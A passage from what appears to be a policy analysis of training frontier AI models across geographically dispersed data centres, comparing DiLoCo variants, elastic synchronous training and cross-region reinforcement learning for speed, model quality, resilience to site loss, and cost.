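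Differences in speed between clusters are another source of error. In the methods described so far, every learner waits for the slowest before an exchange. If learners instead exchange whenever they are ready, a slow one sends corrections to weights that the others have already updated. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Di-PS*, a system from China's National University of Defense Technology and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested this with a billion-weight model on four emulated clusters that exchanged every 64 steps. DiLoCo trained normally when the clusters waited for each other, but without waiting it failed to converge and did worse as the differences in speed grew. Even a 10% spread in speed caused trouble.

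Di-PS keeps the shared weights on a central server, which also records past updates. When a cluster sends an outer gradient that looks abnormal compared with those updates, the server reduces that gradient's influence. In controlled tests, Di-PS trained 1.27 to 4.67 times as fast as the methods that wait, and the team reports similar convergence. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo also lets learners proceed without waiting, mainly to cope with failures.

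The same team used Di-PS to train a model with 100 billion weights over 33 days, on nine clusters with just over 10,000 chips in total. Di-PS took up less than 6% of the training time. That figure measures lost speed, not the quality of the model. The run does suggest that Di-PS works on a model ten times the size of the largest in the scaling study, and on clusters that weren't built to match.

### From a loss gap to extra compute

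A gap of 1% in loss sounds negligible, but loss falls very slowly as compute increases. To a good approximation

L = K × C⁻ᵃ

where L is the loss, C the compute, and K and a are constants. If dispersal makes the loss r times as high, the compute must grow by a factor

q = r^(1/a)

to bring it back down. With a at 0.05, a loss 1% higher gives q = 1.01²⁰ = 1.22, so the state needs 22% more compute.

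The results of Charles and colleagues support an exponent of about that size. In their standard runs, loss fell as model size to the power −0.0953. Compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and they kept the two in proportion, so compute grew as the square of model size. The exponent for compute is therefore half as large, about 0.048, and a 1% gap costs 23%. (Anyone who forgot to halve it would get 11%.)

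The next table shows how much the answer depends on the exponent.

| Gap in loss | Example | Extra compute if a = 0.03 | If a = 0.05 | If a = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2% | 2 learners, 10 billion weights | −6% | −4% | −3% |
| +0.3% | 4 learners, 10 billion weights | +11% | +6% | +4% |
| +0.5% | The same, against one-learner DiLoCo | +18% | +10% | +7% |
| +1.0% | | +39% | +22% | +15% |
| +1.1% | 8 learners, 2.4 billion weights | +44% | +24% | +17% |
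| +1.5% | The same, against one-learner DiLoCo | +64% | +35% | +24% |

The lower exponent is plausible because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Loss therefore has a floor above zero, and a model close to that floor gains less from each increase in compute. Charles and colleagues found that formulas with such a floor predicted their 2.4-billion-weight results slightly better than the pure power law.

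The exponent is also lower when a state can only add data. The billion-weight model that Douillard and colleagues trained in the standard way went from a loss of 2.67 to 2.52 as its data grew from 25 to 100 billion tokens, then to 2.45 at 250 billion. Those figures imply an exponent of 0.042 over the first stretch and 0.031 over the second. A state that plans for a 1% gap can close it with a somewhat larger model and about 22% more compute. If it discovers the gap late in the run, when the model's size is fixed, it may need nearly 40% more.

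The conversion also magnifies small measurement errors. A difference of 0.01 in a loss of 2.67, the smallest difference visible in the Streaming DiLoCo results, corresponds to almost 8% of compute. A small experiment can therefore show "no loss of quality" even if the same method would delay a 100-day run by a week.

Epoch AI's estimate that training across eight nodes hurts quality as much as a 1.5-fold cut in compute now looks pessimistic for larger models. At a scaling exponent of 0.05, that cut corresponds to a 2% gap in loss, which is what Charles and colleagues measured with eight learners at 335 million weights. At 2.4 billion weights, the equivalent cut in compute falls to 1.24-fold. The earlier 100-day run, which grew to 155 days with 3.1% of the time spent waiting, would then take 128 days. With four learners and the gap measured at 10 billion weights, it would take about 110 days.

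For a state with good fibre, DiLoCo is no better than synchronous training. Synchronous training over a few hundred to a thousand kilometres takes roughly 4% to 7% longer with no loss of quality, while four DiLoCo learners use 6% to 10% more compute, not counting any time spent waiting. DiLoCo is the better choice when bandwidth is scarce, when the link loses a lot of data, or when the sites are an ocean apart. With only two learners, it may be the better choice even without these conditions, since the evidence shows no penalty in that case.

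### How far the tests are from the frontier

The largest model in the scaling study had 10 billion weights and trained on 200 billion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. The same rule gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ for Epoch AI's hypothetical run, which was about 100 times the size of Grok 4. Grok 4 therefore used about 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations, around 40,000 times as many as the largest model in the study. The Di-PS run's chips could have performed at most 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 33 days at their full theoretical speed, about a fiftieth of Grok 4's total, but the run's headline result concerns time rather than quality.

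According to an unconfirmed claim, Core Automation trained a mixture of experts with about 32 billion weights at two sites some 9,000 miles apart, over a 25-gigabit link, and got about 1% fewer bits per byte than with standard training. Jerry Tworek launched this laboratory after leaving OpenAI in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Bits per byte measures loss per unit of text, so the loss would also be about 1% lower. The link could plausibly handle the traffic, because 32 billion 16-bit numbers would cross it in about 20 seconds, which is tolerable once every hundred steps or so. The gain is harder to believe. It is five times what Charles and colleagues found with two learners at 10 billion weights, and could simply reflect a poorly tuned baseline. Without a published account of the test, a planner should disregard the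 claim.

The scaling study tested only dense models, which use every weight on every token, so its results may not apply to mixtures of experts. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes an open model with 535 billion weights that uses about 23 billion of them on any one token. Each expert in such a model trains on only a fraction of its learner's data between exchanges, so its updates draw on less data and may drift more than a dense model's. They could instead drift less if size itself reduces interference. The dense results can't show which effect is larger, so a state would have to find out with its own mid-sized runs before committing a frontier run to DiLoCo.

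## Training that continues when a site fails

Most of the DiLoCo methods described so far reduce traffic between sites but still make every learner wait for the others at each exchange. If a strike destroys one of four sites, the other three train until the next exchange and then stop. The run can continue only if its software drops the missing site and keeps the others synchronized, or lets the learners proceed without waiting for each other.

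### Dropping a site from a synchronous run

Elastic data parallelism changes the number of model copies during a run. When a chip fails, the software removes the group of chips holding the affected copy, reconnects the other groups and repeats the interrupted step. The run then processes smaller batches until the removed group returns.

Google has used this method in production. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on the model, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more without the method, and the run kept about 97% of its throughput while the failed group recovered. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) adds that the run was synchronous and spanned several data centres.

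At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues trained 12 copies of a model on 98,000 chips in four nearby buildings, with 8,192 chips per copy. In a test more like a strike, they killed one entire copy. The run stalled for about three minutes, then continued with 11 copies at the same speed per chip. When the twelfth copy came back, it fetched the current weights from a healthy copy and contributed a gradient of zero for one step, which left it identical to the others.

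Rejoining took about another 100 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that their method raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, but this assumes two fixes that they had not yet retested at full scale. The same calculation gives about 72% with the stalls they measured. The difference matters for a run that has a failure every 18 minutes, but hardly matters for a single strike, since any state could tolerate losing three minutes.

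Meta also tested whether missing copies harm the model. On 256 chips, it trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active weights and removed up to three copies at once, for as long as 4,000 steps. The models' loss fluctuated but returned to the level of an undisturbed run. So a state with good fibre and a full copy of the model at each site may not need DiLoCo to keep training after losing a site. However, Meta's test left the network and the coordinating software intact, and an attacker might not.

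### Learners that never wait

Google DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026. It moves the outer optimiser to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the model into 24 fragments and updates one fragment per step, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps. An update works as follows:

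1. After every training step, each learner tells the synchroniser how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, K. This is the minimum quorum, and in most of the experiments K was 1.
3. The synchroniser waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that slower learners can take part.
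4. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, gives each version a weight, and applies the outer update to its own master copy.
5. It sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their old versions. They have kept training throughout.

The grace window uses only spare time. An exchange can take up to two training steps without delaying anyone, so

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

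If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum 1 second and synchronisation 4 seconds, then 5 seconds are left, and the synchroniser can wait for most of that time.

This short wait can prevent a large loss in model quality. Google's team trained a model with 2 billion weights on eight learners using two generations of chips, one 18% slower than the other, and added random differences in speed. Waiting for all eight learners gave 84% goodput and an average score of 37.6 on vision tests. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100% but the vision score fell to 25.7, because the synchroniser often merged the work of one learner at a time. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and brought the score back to 37.0.

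The weight given to each learner is

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose one learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. A slower learner with the same batch size has processed 12 million tokens in 12 steps, so it gets half the first learner's weight. A third has lost half its chips and processed 12 million tokens in 24 steps. It gets only a quarter of the first learner's weight, because its smaller batches made each step noisier. A damaged site can therefore keep contributing, but with less influence than an intact one.

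### The simulated goodput

To measure goodput, the share of cluster time spent on useful steps, Google's team simulated clusters far larger than the ones it used for training. In the simulations, each chip failed at random about once a year. When a chip failed, its whole slice (a block of linked chips) dropped out and returned after a random delay. The table shows the results.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
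|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 decoupled learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 decoupled learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 decoupled learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 decoupled learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. In an elastic run, each failure briefly stops every chip. If the chips are split among eight learners, each failure stops only one learner, and each learner has a failure about every three and a half minutes. A single elastic run on 150,000 chips has the same failure rate as one learner and the same goodput, 88%.

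*Decoupled DiLoCo*, DeepMind's announcement of the method (Douillard, 2026), compares the method's 88% with 27% for ordinary data parallelism. The 58% for elastic training is a fairer baseline, since Google was already training that way. Compared with elastic training, a run with eight learners is 1.52 times as fast on 1.2 million chips, but only 1.11 times as fast on 150,000.

The assumed failure rate is also pessimistic. Meta's rate of one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 chips is about one failure per chip every 3.4 years. At that rate, the 1.2-million column would correspond to a cluster of about 4 million chips, close to the 3.7 million in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, and the 150,000 column to a cluster of about half a million. A smaller cluster with equally short pauses would gain less than 11% from decoupling.

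Synchronous training may improve too. *SPARe* (2026), a redundancy scheme for synchronous runs, claims to improve training time by 40% to 50% over methods that rely on saved copies or plain replication, based on parameters for a cluster of 600,000 chips.

### Whether the model gets worse

The main quality test used a model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. Without failures, the average score on text tests was 70.1 for data parallelism and 69.8 for eight decoupled learners. With failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, data parallelism scored 69.7 and the decoupled learners again scored 69.8. Scores on vision tests were similarly close.

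Google's team concludes that the methods perform equally well, but benchmark averages are too noisy to show a small penalty. The decoupled model scored higher with failures at the rate for 150,000 chips (70.1) than with none. In another of the team's tests, a model with 2 billion weights gained 2.7 points on text when its training data grew fivefold. At that rate, a gain of 0.3 points corresponds to about 20% more compute. The results make a large penalty unlikely, but they can't exclude one of 10% or 20%, which is roughly what the loss measurements of Charles and colleagues imply for four to eight learners.

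In shorter runs, decoupled training did worse on vision but slightly better on text. It was 2.1 points behind on vision for a 5-billion-weight model trained on 72 billion tokens, and 0.9 points behind for a 9-billion-weight model trained on 141 billion tokens. The vision gap disappeared in the trillion-token run, so longer training may remove it.

The same experiments provide some of the missing evidence on mixtures of experts. A model with 2.8 billion active weights scored 68.4 on text when trained with data parallelism, 67.9 with eight decoupled learners, and 68.4 when those learners also suffered heavy failures. At least at this size, training a mixture of experts on separate learners did no obvious harm.

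### The gain comes from decoupling, not distance

The goodput simulation has settings for the number of chips, how often they fail, how much their speeds vary and how long repairs and reconfiguration take, but not for the distance between learners. Its 88% result would be the same for eight learners in one building as for eight spread across a continent.

Google's run with 12 billion weights points the same way. Its eight learners (three in the American West, two in the Great Plains, two in the South and one in the Midwest) trained at about the same speed as eight in a single data centre. A dispersed, decoupled run at 88% goodput trains about 50% faster than an elastic campus at 58%, but the speed-up comes from the decoupling, which the campus could also get by changing its software.

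Douillard says the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation, but the speedup owes more to the slow links than to the method. At 16 bits per weight, the full gradient is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 to 96 seconds to cross a link of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. An average fragment takes 2 to 4 seconds and travels while the chips compute. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because the synchronous run had less bandwidth than it would normally have. NVIDIA's synchronous run between Chicago and Virginia, which had a suitable link, lost only 4% of its speed.

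Decoupled DiLoCo does need much less bandwidth than data parallelism. For a model with 5 billion weights spread over eight data centres, with one-second steps, the team calculated that keeping chips busy 95% of the time takes 198 gigabits per second with data parallelism. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 if it compresses each number to 4 bits.

Dispersal does not cause the goodput gain, but decoupling greatly reduces the added burden of dispersal. The copies drift apart between exchanges whether the learners are 10 metres or 1,000 km apart, so a developer that runs eight learners on one campus to cope with failures has already accepted the resulting loss of quality. Moving them to distant sites adds the cost of links, buildings and staff, but almost no further loss of quality, as long as each exchange still fits within two training steps.

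How much this helps a racing state depends on whether it would decouple its run anyway. In the 1.2-million-chip simulation, decoupled training is 1.52 times as fast as elastic training. Even if eight learners need 24% more compute to match the quality of a single-site run, the developer finishes about 18% sooner and can disperse with little further loss of speed. At the failure rate for 150,000 chips, decoupling would be slower overall if it needed more than 11% extra compute. A developer on a single campus would then have no reason to decouple for speed, so a state that decoupled in order to disperse should attribute the net slowdown to dispersal. With good fibre, it could avoid that slowdown by using elastic synchronous training between sites.

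### From broken chips to a destroyed site

In the simulation, chips fail independently and their slices later return to service. With eight learners and 1.2 million chips, some part of the system was training practically 100% of the time, because all eight learners were almost never down together. A strike would remove every chip at a site at once and permanently, and a rival could hit several sites on the same night. So neither the 88% goodput nor the near-perfect uptime predicts how a run would fare under attack. The time the surviving sites would need to finish depends mainly on their remaining computing power.

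Douillard reports that a run kept training after losing entire learners and reabsorbed them when they returned. A Google experiment meant to show how developers could borrow idle chips is more informative. The team trained a model with 2 billion weights on 128 billion tokens, using four permanent learners and up to 12 more that came and went to imitate a day-night cycle. In the most extreme version, the run lost three-quarters of its learners whenever the borrowed ones left. It finished with a text score of 60.7, against 60.6 for a run with four learners throughout, and its loss was 0.23% higher.

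These departures were scheduled, but a sudden loss should be only slightly worse for the surviving learners. The synchroniser uses only the fragments that reach it, and it collects each fragment from every working learner at least once every 24 steps or so. If each step takes 5 seconds, destroying a site would lose about two minutes of that site's work.

Google's team also keeps the outer update about the same size however many learners remain, by averaging the lengths and directions of the learners' outer gradients separately. These gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel in a plain average, which gets shorter as learners join. With plain averaging, a fall from eight learners to four would make each outer update about 41% longer, and the outer optimiser might need retuning during the outage.

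Unlike a temporary outage, the permanent loss of a site leaves some training data unread, because each learner trains on its own share. The state would need copies of that data elsewhere and a way to give the unread part to the surviving learners. If the state builds a replacement site, the new learner can copy the weights and optimiser state from a healthy one, then apply the updates it missed during the transfer. The other learners can keep training meanwhile if the link can carry an extra eighth of the model per training step.

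A site that reconnects after being cut off could cause a different problem. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026), a proposed improvement to the outer optimiser, points out that Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't explicitly account for how out of date each update is. A learner that has trained alone for hours may have processed many tokens, so the weighting formula would give its outdated update a lot of influence. Google's remedy is to make a learner that has been away too long take a fresh copy from a healthy peer before it contributes again.

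### The synchroniser as a target

The synchroniser is, in principle, a shared weakness. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* compares the design to a parameter server, an older arrangement in which one machine holds the master copy and the others send it their updates. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) compared fault-tolerance methods on eight chips. A parameter server that didn't wait for every worker kept going when one crashed, but they note that the damage depends on whether a worker or the server fails.

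Google's synchroniser has one part for each learner, and each part keeps running when its learner fails. The team expects few faults in these parts because they run on ordinary processors, which are more stable than AI chips. That is a good argument about wear and tear, but a missile would destroy both kinds of hardware. If all the parts were in one data centre, a single strike could stop the merging for every site. If each part were next to its learner, a strike would destroy both, and the design relies on the part still running after the learner fails. The goodput simulation covers neither case because only AI chips fail in it.

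Losing the synchroniser probably wouldn't ruin a run. The learners don't wait for it, so they would keep training while their copies of the model drifted apart. In the original DiLoCo tests, stretching the interval between exchanges to 1,000 steps raised the loss by only about 1%. A thousand 5-second steps take 83 minutes, so if larger models behave similarly, operators might have an hour or more to start a replacement without much harm. The synchroniser holds only the weights and the running total of past updates, and needs far less computing power than a learner. A state could therefore keep standby synchronisers at several sites, along with regular saves of the whole run.

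Standbys create a new problem if an attack cuts the network instead of destroying a site. Two groups of sites that can't reach each other might each start a synchroniser and, with a quorum of one, continue training separate models with half the chips each. Requiring more than half of the learners for every update would prevent this, because only one group could have a majority. But with eight learners, updates would stop if four were lost, until someone lowered the threshold by hand. The state would have to decide in advance who may do that, and how they would check that the missing sites were destroyed and not just cut off.

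Other researchers want to remove the centre altogether. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), learners exchange updates with a few peers at a time, so a slow or broken learner affects only its neighbours, provided the software can skip or reschedule failed exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies agree only approximately. It reports better tolerance of communication failures and learning that is comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matches it. These designs have no central machine for an attacker to target. But none of this work has shown a frontier-scale run surviving the failure of a distant site, and continued activity is poor evidence that a run has survived. In one of Aljbab and Barrak's tests, a peer-to-peer run processed 17.9% more samples after losing a worker, but its loss fell no faster than in a run without failures.

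## Costs and savings beyond pretraining

After pretraining, developers train a model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. RL is much easier to split across sites than pretraining, because most of the chips only generate attempts. But several sites usually cost more to build, staff and guard than one, although a state may need several if no single location can supply enough electricity.

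### Reinforcement learning across sites

In a typical set-up, one cluster, the trainer, updates the weights. The other chips, the generators, download the latest weights, write attempts and send back the text. The generators never exchange gradients with each other. A trillion weights at 8 bits each total 8 terabits, which take 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Pretraining over the same link would require sending twice as much data after perhaps every 5 seconds of computing.

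RL steps are far longer because each attempt may run to thousands of tokens. Generators that work for 20 minutes and then wait 80 seconds for new weights to download lose about 6% of their time. They lose almost none if they keep working with the old weights during the download.

Synthetic data generation, in which a model writes text for later training, is easier still. Each site has to receive the weights only once. A trillion tokens at 4 bytes each would take just over five minutes to send back over the same link.

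Developers can also shrink the weight updates without losing information. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 1% to 3% of a model's weights change in one RL step. RL changes each weight by around a millionth per step, and generators store the weights in a 16-bit format that rounds such small changes away. Near 0.01, for example, neighbouring values in that format are about 0.00006 apart, so the stored value of a weight that moves steadily by a millionth per step changes about once in 60 steps, which fits the measured share. The trainer keeps more precise numbers, so the small changes still add up.

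Ruan and colleagues cut each transfer by a factor of 79 for a model with 8 billion weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) claims a reduction of about 100 times with a similar method. A site that misses a few updates can also catch up with a small transfer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that over 98% of weights were unchanged even between versions eight steps apart.

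### Learning from outdated attempts

Generators that don't wait for new weights use an older version of the model, so their attempts may contain mistakes that the current model no longer makes. Common RL methods scale each token's influence by the ratio of its probabilities under the newer and older weights. If the versions differ too much, a few tokens with extreme ratios can dominate an update.

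The best-known test of RL with distant generators is *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), in which the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights using contributors' machines around the world. Sending 62 gigabytes of weights to every machine took 14 minutes on average. In the shorter of the two main experiments, it took about another 22 minutes to collect enough checked attempts for the trainer's next batch. The total of 36 minutes is longer than one 22-minute training step but shorter than two, so the team trained on attempts that were two steps old.

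Distance causes only part of this delay. Jaghouar and colleagues note that Meta used asynchronous RL for Llama 4, and on a single campus the attempts are already one step old. An 80-second transfer over a 100-gigabit link would make them older by less than a tenth of a 20-minute step.

Before the main run, the team tested delays of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and its rewards rose as fast as in synchronous training. That is encouraging, but the model was small and its attempts were short. The team's larger models became unstable, and Jaghouar and colleagues traced much of the instability to growing gradients and to extreme probability ratios, which they capped. They did not run the 32-billion-weight model at a single site for comparison. The finished model also scored only slightly higher than its starting model on mathematics and coding (78.8 against 76.6 on one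 mathematics test), so a modest loss of quality would be hard to detect.

*INTELLECT-3* (2025), the successor, also describes asynchronous training on older attempts, but that alone doesn't show how much distance slows training. Ruan and colleagues measured this better by training models with 4 to 14 billion weights in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the full 8-billion-weight model took 128 seconds, while generating a batch of attempts took about 45. By sending only the changed weights, they came within 8.91% of the speed of an ideal single-site system.

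The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the largest documented case, a commercial one. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained a model with just over a trillion weights on AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. The changes to the weights compressed to a few gigabytes per step. The services that generated attempts, in the United States and Europe, downloaded these changes from ordinary cloud storage and had no direct connection to the trainer. Those services and the ones that ran the coding environments had partial and full outages, but training continued. Cursor doesn't report how much speed it lost during the outages or compare the run with a single-site one, so this is stronger evidence that the method works than that it works without slowing training.

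### The trainer can still be a single target

These runs mostly disperse the generators. Prime Intellect kept its trainer on one trusted cluster. A strike on such a cluster would stop an RL run no matter how many generators survived, so the state would need a second cluster able to take over.

A state should be able to afford a standby cluster for the trainer. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much compute on generating attempts as on training, so its trainer used under a fifth of the total. The standby cluster could generate attempts until the state needed it for training, provided its chips had fast enough connections. It would also need recent copies of the trainer's precise weights and optimiser state, since generators hold only rounded weights. For a trillion-weight model that stores three 32-bit numbers per weight, each copy would be 12 terabytes and take 16 minutes to send at 100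 gigabits per second.

Alternatively, the state could split the trainer itself. Its parts would then have to exchange full gradients, as in pretraining, but less often. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates in about 22 minutes, or one every 165 seconds. At that pace, exchanging a trillion-weight gradient would add about 10% to training time on a 1-terabit link and 1% on a 10-terabit link. A frontier trainer might well update more often, which would raise both percentages.

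### How much compute each stage uses

The savings from RL depend on its share of the work, which frontier developers rarely disclose. The best recent figures are for final training runs as a whole, which include both pretraining and RL. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6% over later periods, the last of which ended in September 2025. The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

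An older Epoch AI estimate divides AI power use about equally between training, experiments and serving users. That would make training about half of research compute, far more than Denain and Wu found. Denain and Wu's figures deserve more weight for research spending because the Chinese totals come from stock-market filings, though the split still involves a lot of estimation. Serving users also takes a large share. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

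Small experiments and customer requests fit within a single site, so dispersal hardly slows them. If the final run takes 10% to 23% of research compute and dispersal makes it 7% longer, total research compute rises by only 0.7% to 1.6%. But a seven-day delay to the final run remains unless the state moves chips from other work to make up the time.

The evidence suggests that RL takes a growing share of the compute in the final run. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, attributes 18 months of progress in OpenAI's models to RL and other later training on a single pretrained model. It also thinks OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, which could push the share back down. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that later training used more compute than pretraining the underlying model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of the compute went to additional training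 and RL.

A frontier developer probably spends a smaller share on RL than Cursor did, because Cursor started from an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already pretrained. Suppose a 100-day run has 60 days of pretraining and 40 of RL. With good fibre, a 7% slowdown adds about four days to pretraining, and the RL phase adds between zero and four more. With poor fibre and eight DiLoCo learners, the 28% slowdown calculated earlier adds 17 days to pretraining, compared with 28 if the whole run were pretraining. RL therefore reduces the delay most where links are poor, since links good enough for synchronous pretraining cause little delay anyway.

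### Building and guarding several sites

Several costs of extra sites grow with the square root of the number of sites, if total capacity stays the same. For example, four square sites have twice the total perimeter of one square campus with the same total area. The safety margin of spare parts also doubles. A campus that expects 400 failures of some part between deliveries needs 440 in stock for a margin of two standard deviations. Four sites expecting 100 failures each need 120 apiece for the same margin, or 480 in total. The sites could share spares, but only if parts can travel quickly between them.

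Other costs grow in direct proportion to the number of sites, because each site needs its own guards, technicians and security monitoring. If each site needed 200 additional staff at $200,000 each, staffing the 22 additional sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would cost $40 million per site, or $880 million in total, each year. That total is less than 0.4% of the $240 billion for buildings and chips. It might be harder to find several thousand people with the right skills and security clearances than to pay them.

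Land and construction could cost more. Epoch AI cites a survey in which building a megawatt of computing capacity cost $9.3 million in San Antonio, $15 million in Reno and $11.7 million on average. For the 7.7 gigawatts of computing equipment in Epoch AI's design, paying the average price instead of the lowest adds about $18 billion, over 40 times the estimated cost of the network. That is close to a worst case, since a single huge campus in the cheapest market would probably push up local prices or fail to get power at all.

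Needing permits for several sites makes it more likely that at least one opens late, but less likely that they all do. If each of four sites independently has an 80% chance of opening on time, there is a 41% chance that all four do and a 0.16% chance that none does. A single campus with the same odds has a 20% chance of opening late. If the training software lets sites join late, the state could start on the sites that were ready. The fibre needs permits too, and Epoch AI expects them to be complicated where routes cross state borders.

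Dispersing training through data parallelism makes cyber security harder because every site holds a full copy of the model. If each site had a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen, a state with four sites would face about an 8% annual risk of at least one theft, and a state with 23 sites would face a 37% risk. These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they aren't in practice, since one stolen password might open every site. RL generators also need the full model. Cursor could use a partner's chips and commercial cloud storage, but a state trying to keep its weights secret would have to secure every generating site nearly as well as its trainer.

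The last disadvantage of dispersal is harder to quantify. Epoch AI points out that any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, while some methods that need heavy communication work only there. The trend towards RL and synthetic data favours dispersal, but a new algorithm could reverse it. A state with four equal sites could then train at only one of them, on a quarter of its chips. A state with the 23-site design would be much worse off, because its largest site has 779 megawatts, less than 8% of the total. Fewer, larger sites hedge against changes in algorithms, but they also leave an attacker fewer sites to destroy.

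### Why companies might disperse anyway

Epoch AI gives six reasons why dispersal helps with electricity. Dispersed sites could use spare capacity at existing power plants, and the largest suitable American plant Epoch found had only about 800 megawatts to spare. Utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and grid connections for large users take years. A sudden change in demand from a 10-gigawatt campus could destabilise a grid, and few transmission lines can carry that much power. A network of sites can also keep growing after its original campuses are full.

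The first reason looks strong. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they cut their demand during peaks totalling 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time.

Splitting a 10-gigawatt campus into 400-megawatt sites wouldn't by itself avoid long waits for a grid connection. American requests for 200 megawatts or more take more than 55 months, and all 23 sites in Epoch AI's design are above that size. To connect sooner, the sites would need some other advantage, such as being next to a power plant or agreeing to reduce demand at peak times.

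How strongly transmission limits favor dispersal also depends on the country. America's highest-capacity corridors carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, but China, India and the European Union have high-voltage direct-current lines, some of which carry over 10 gigawatts. A Chinese planner might therefore find it easier than an American one to power a single giant campus, and would then have to justify more of the cost of dispersal on security grounds.

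Where the power constraint is real, avoiding it can easily save more time than slower training loses. If four sites could open six months before one large campus, a state that lost a week to slower training would still finish its first run almost six months earlier.

In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single campuses and disperse only when they had no other option. It forecast single sites of up to about a gigawatt and, for runs above 10 gigawatts, networks of sites with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. The forecast is vague about runs between those sizes, although Epoch AI also expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before dispersing. This gap matters because Epoch AI separately projects that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

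### What companies are building in 2026

Cursor spread its RL over several regions, but it is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, including pretraining, in one data centre, Colossus 2. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in September 2026 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, and Cursor puts its capacity at the equivalent of a million NVIDIA H100 chips. Cursor may simply be using the chips its partner has, but the choice is consistent with the technical evidence that pretraining gains more from being in one place than RL does.

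Microsoft has gone further towards dispersal by linking its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta, about 1,100 km away. Mark Russinovich, its chief technology officer for cloud computing, had earlier called training across data centres "inevitable" because of power limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. He also suggested that the sites would need to be fairly close together. Microsoft is still planning giant campuses, with several gigawatts planned for the Wisconsin site alone.

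Both cases are consistent with Epoch AI's forecast. The two companies are building the largest sites they can, and Microsoft is connecting some of its sites. But Crusoe, a data-centre developer, says it designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts. If the campus gets that much power, a 10-gigawatt training run might fit on that one site.

### The part of the cost due to survivability

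To find what survivability costs, a planner should subtract the layout that a company would choose for commercial reasons:

extra cost = cost of the survivable layout − cost of the commercial layout

If a run fits on one campus, a company would not use distant sites, so the whole cost of dispersal is attributable to survivability. If a run needs 10 gigawatts, companies may already use several sites, so only the cost of adding more is attributable to survivability. The table applies this to a state that wants eight sites, assuming that a company would use either one or four.

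| Cost of having eight sites | If a company would use one | If a company would use four |
|---|---|---|
| Slower synchronous pretraining on good fibre | 4% to 7% | Little, unless the sites move much farther apart |
| Extra compute with eight DiLoCo learners | About 24% | About 17% |
| Staff, guards and permits | Seven additional sites | Four additional sites |
| Fibre | The whole network | Longer routes and spare links |
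| Standby trainer and synchroniser | All of it | Whatever the company lacks |

The 17% comes from comparing eight learners with four. Four learners need about 6% more compute than standard training. Pairing neighbouring sites into four learners would avoid most of the 17%, so for a very large run on good links, survivability probably adds a few per cent at most to training time. Buildings could still cost billions more if the additional sites are in expensive places.

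These savings disappear if the sites companies choose for their electricity are too close together. Besides the neighbouring pairs in Georgia and New Jersey, six of Epoch AI's 23 sites lie within about 140 km of Chicago and hold 23% of the total power. A regional blackout could stop all six. A company might also use only two sites, as Microsoft's Wisconsin–Atlanta link would allow, and one successful strike could then remove about half its capacity.

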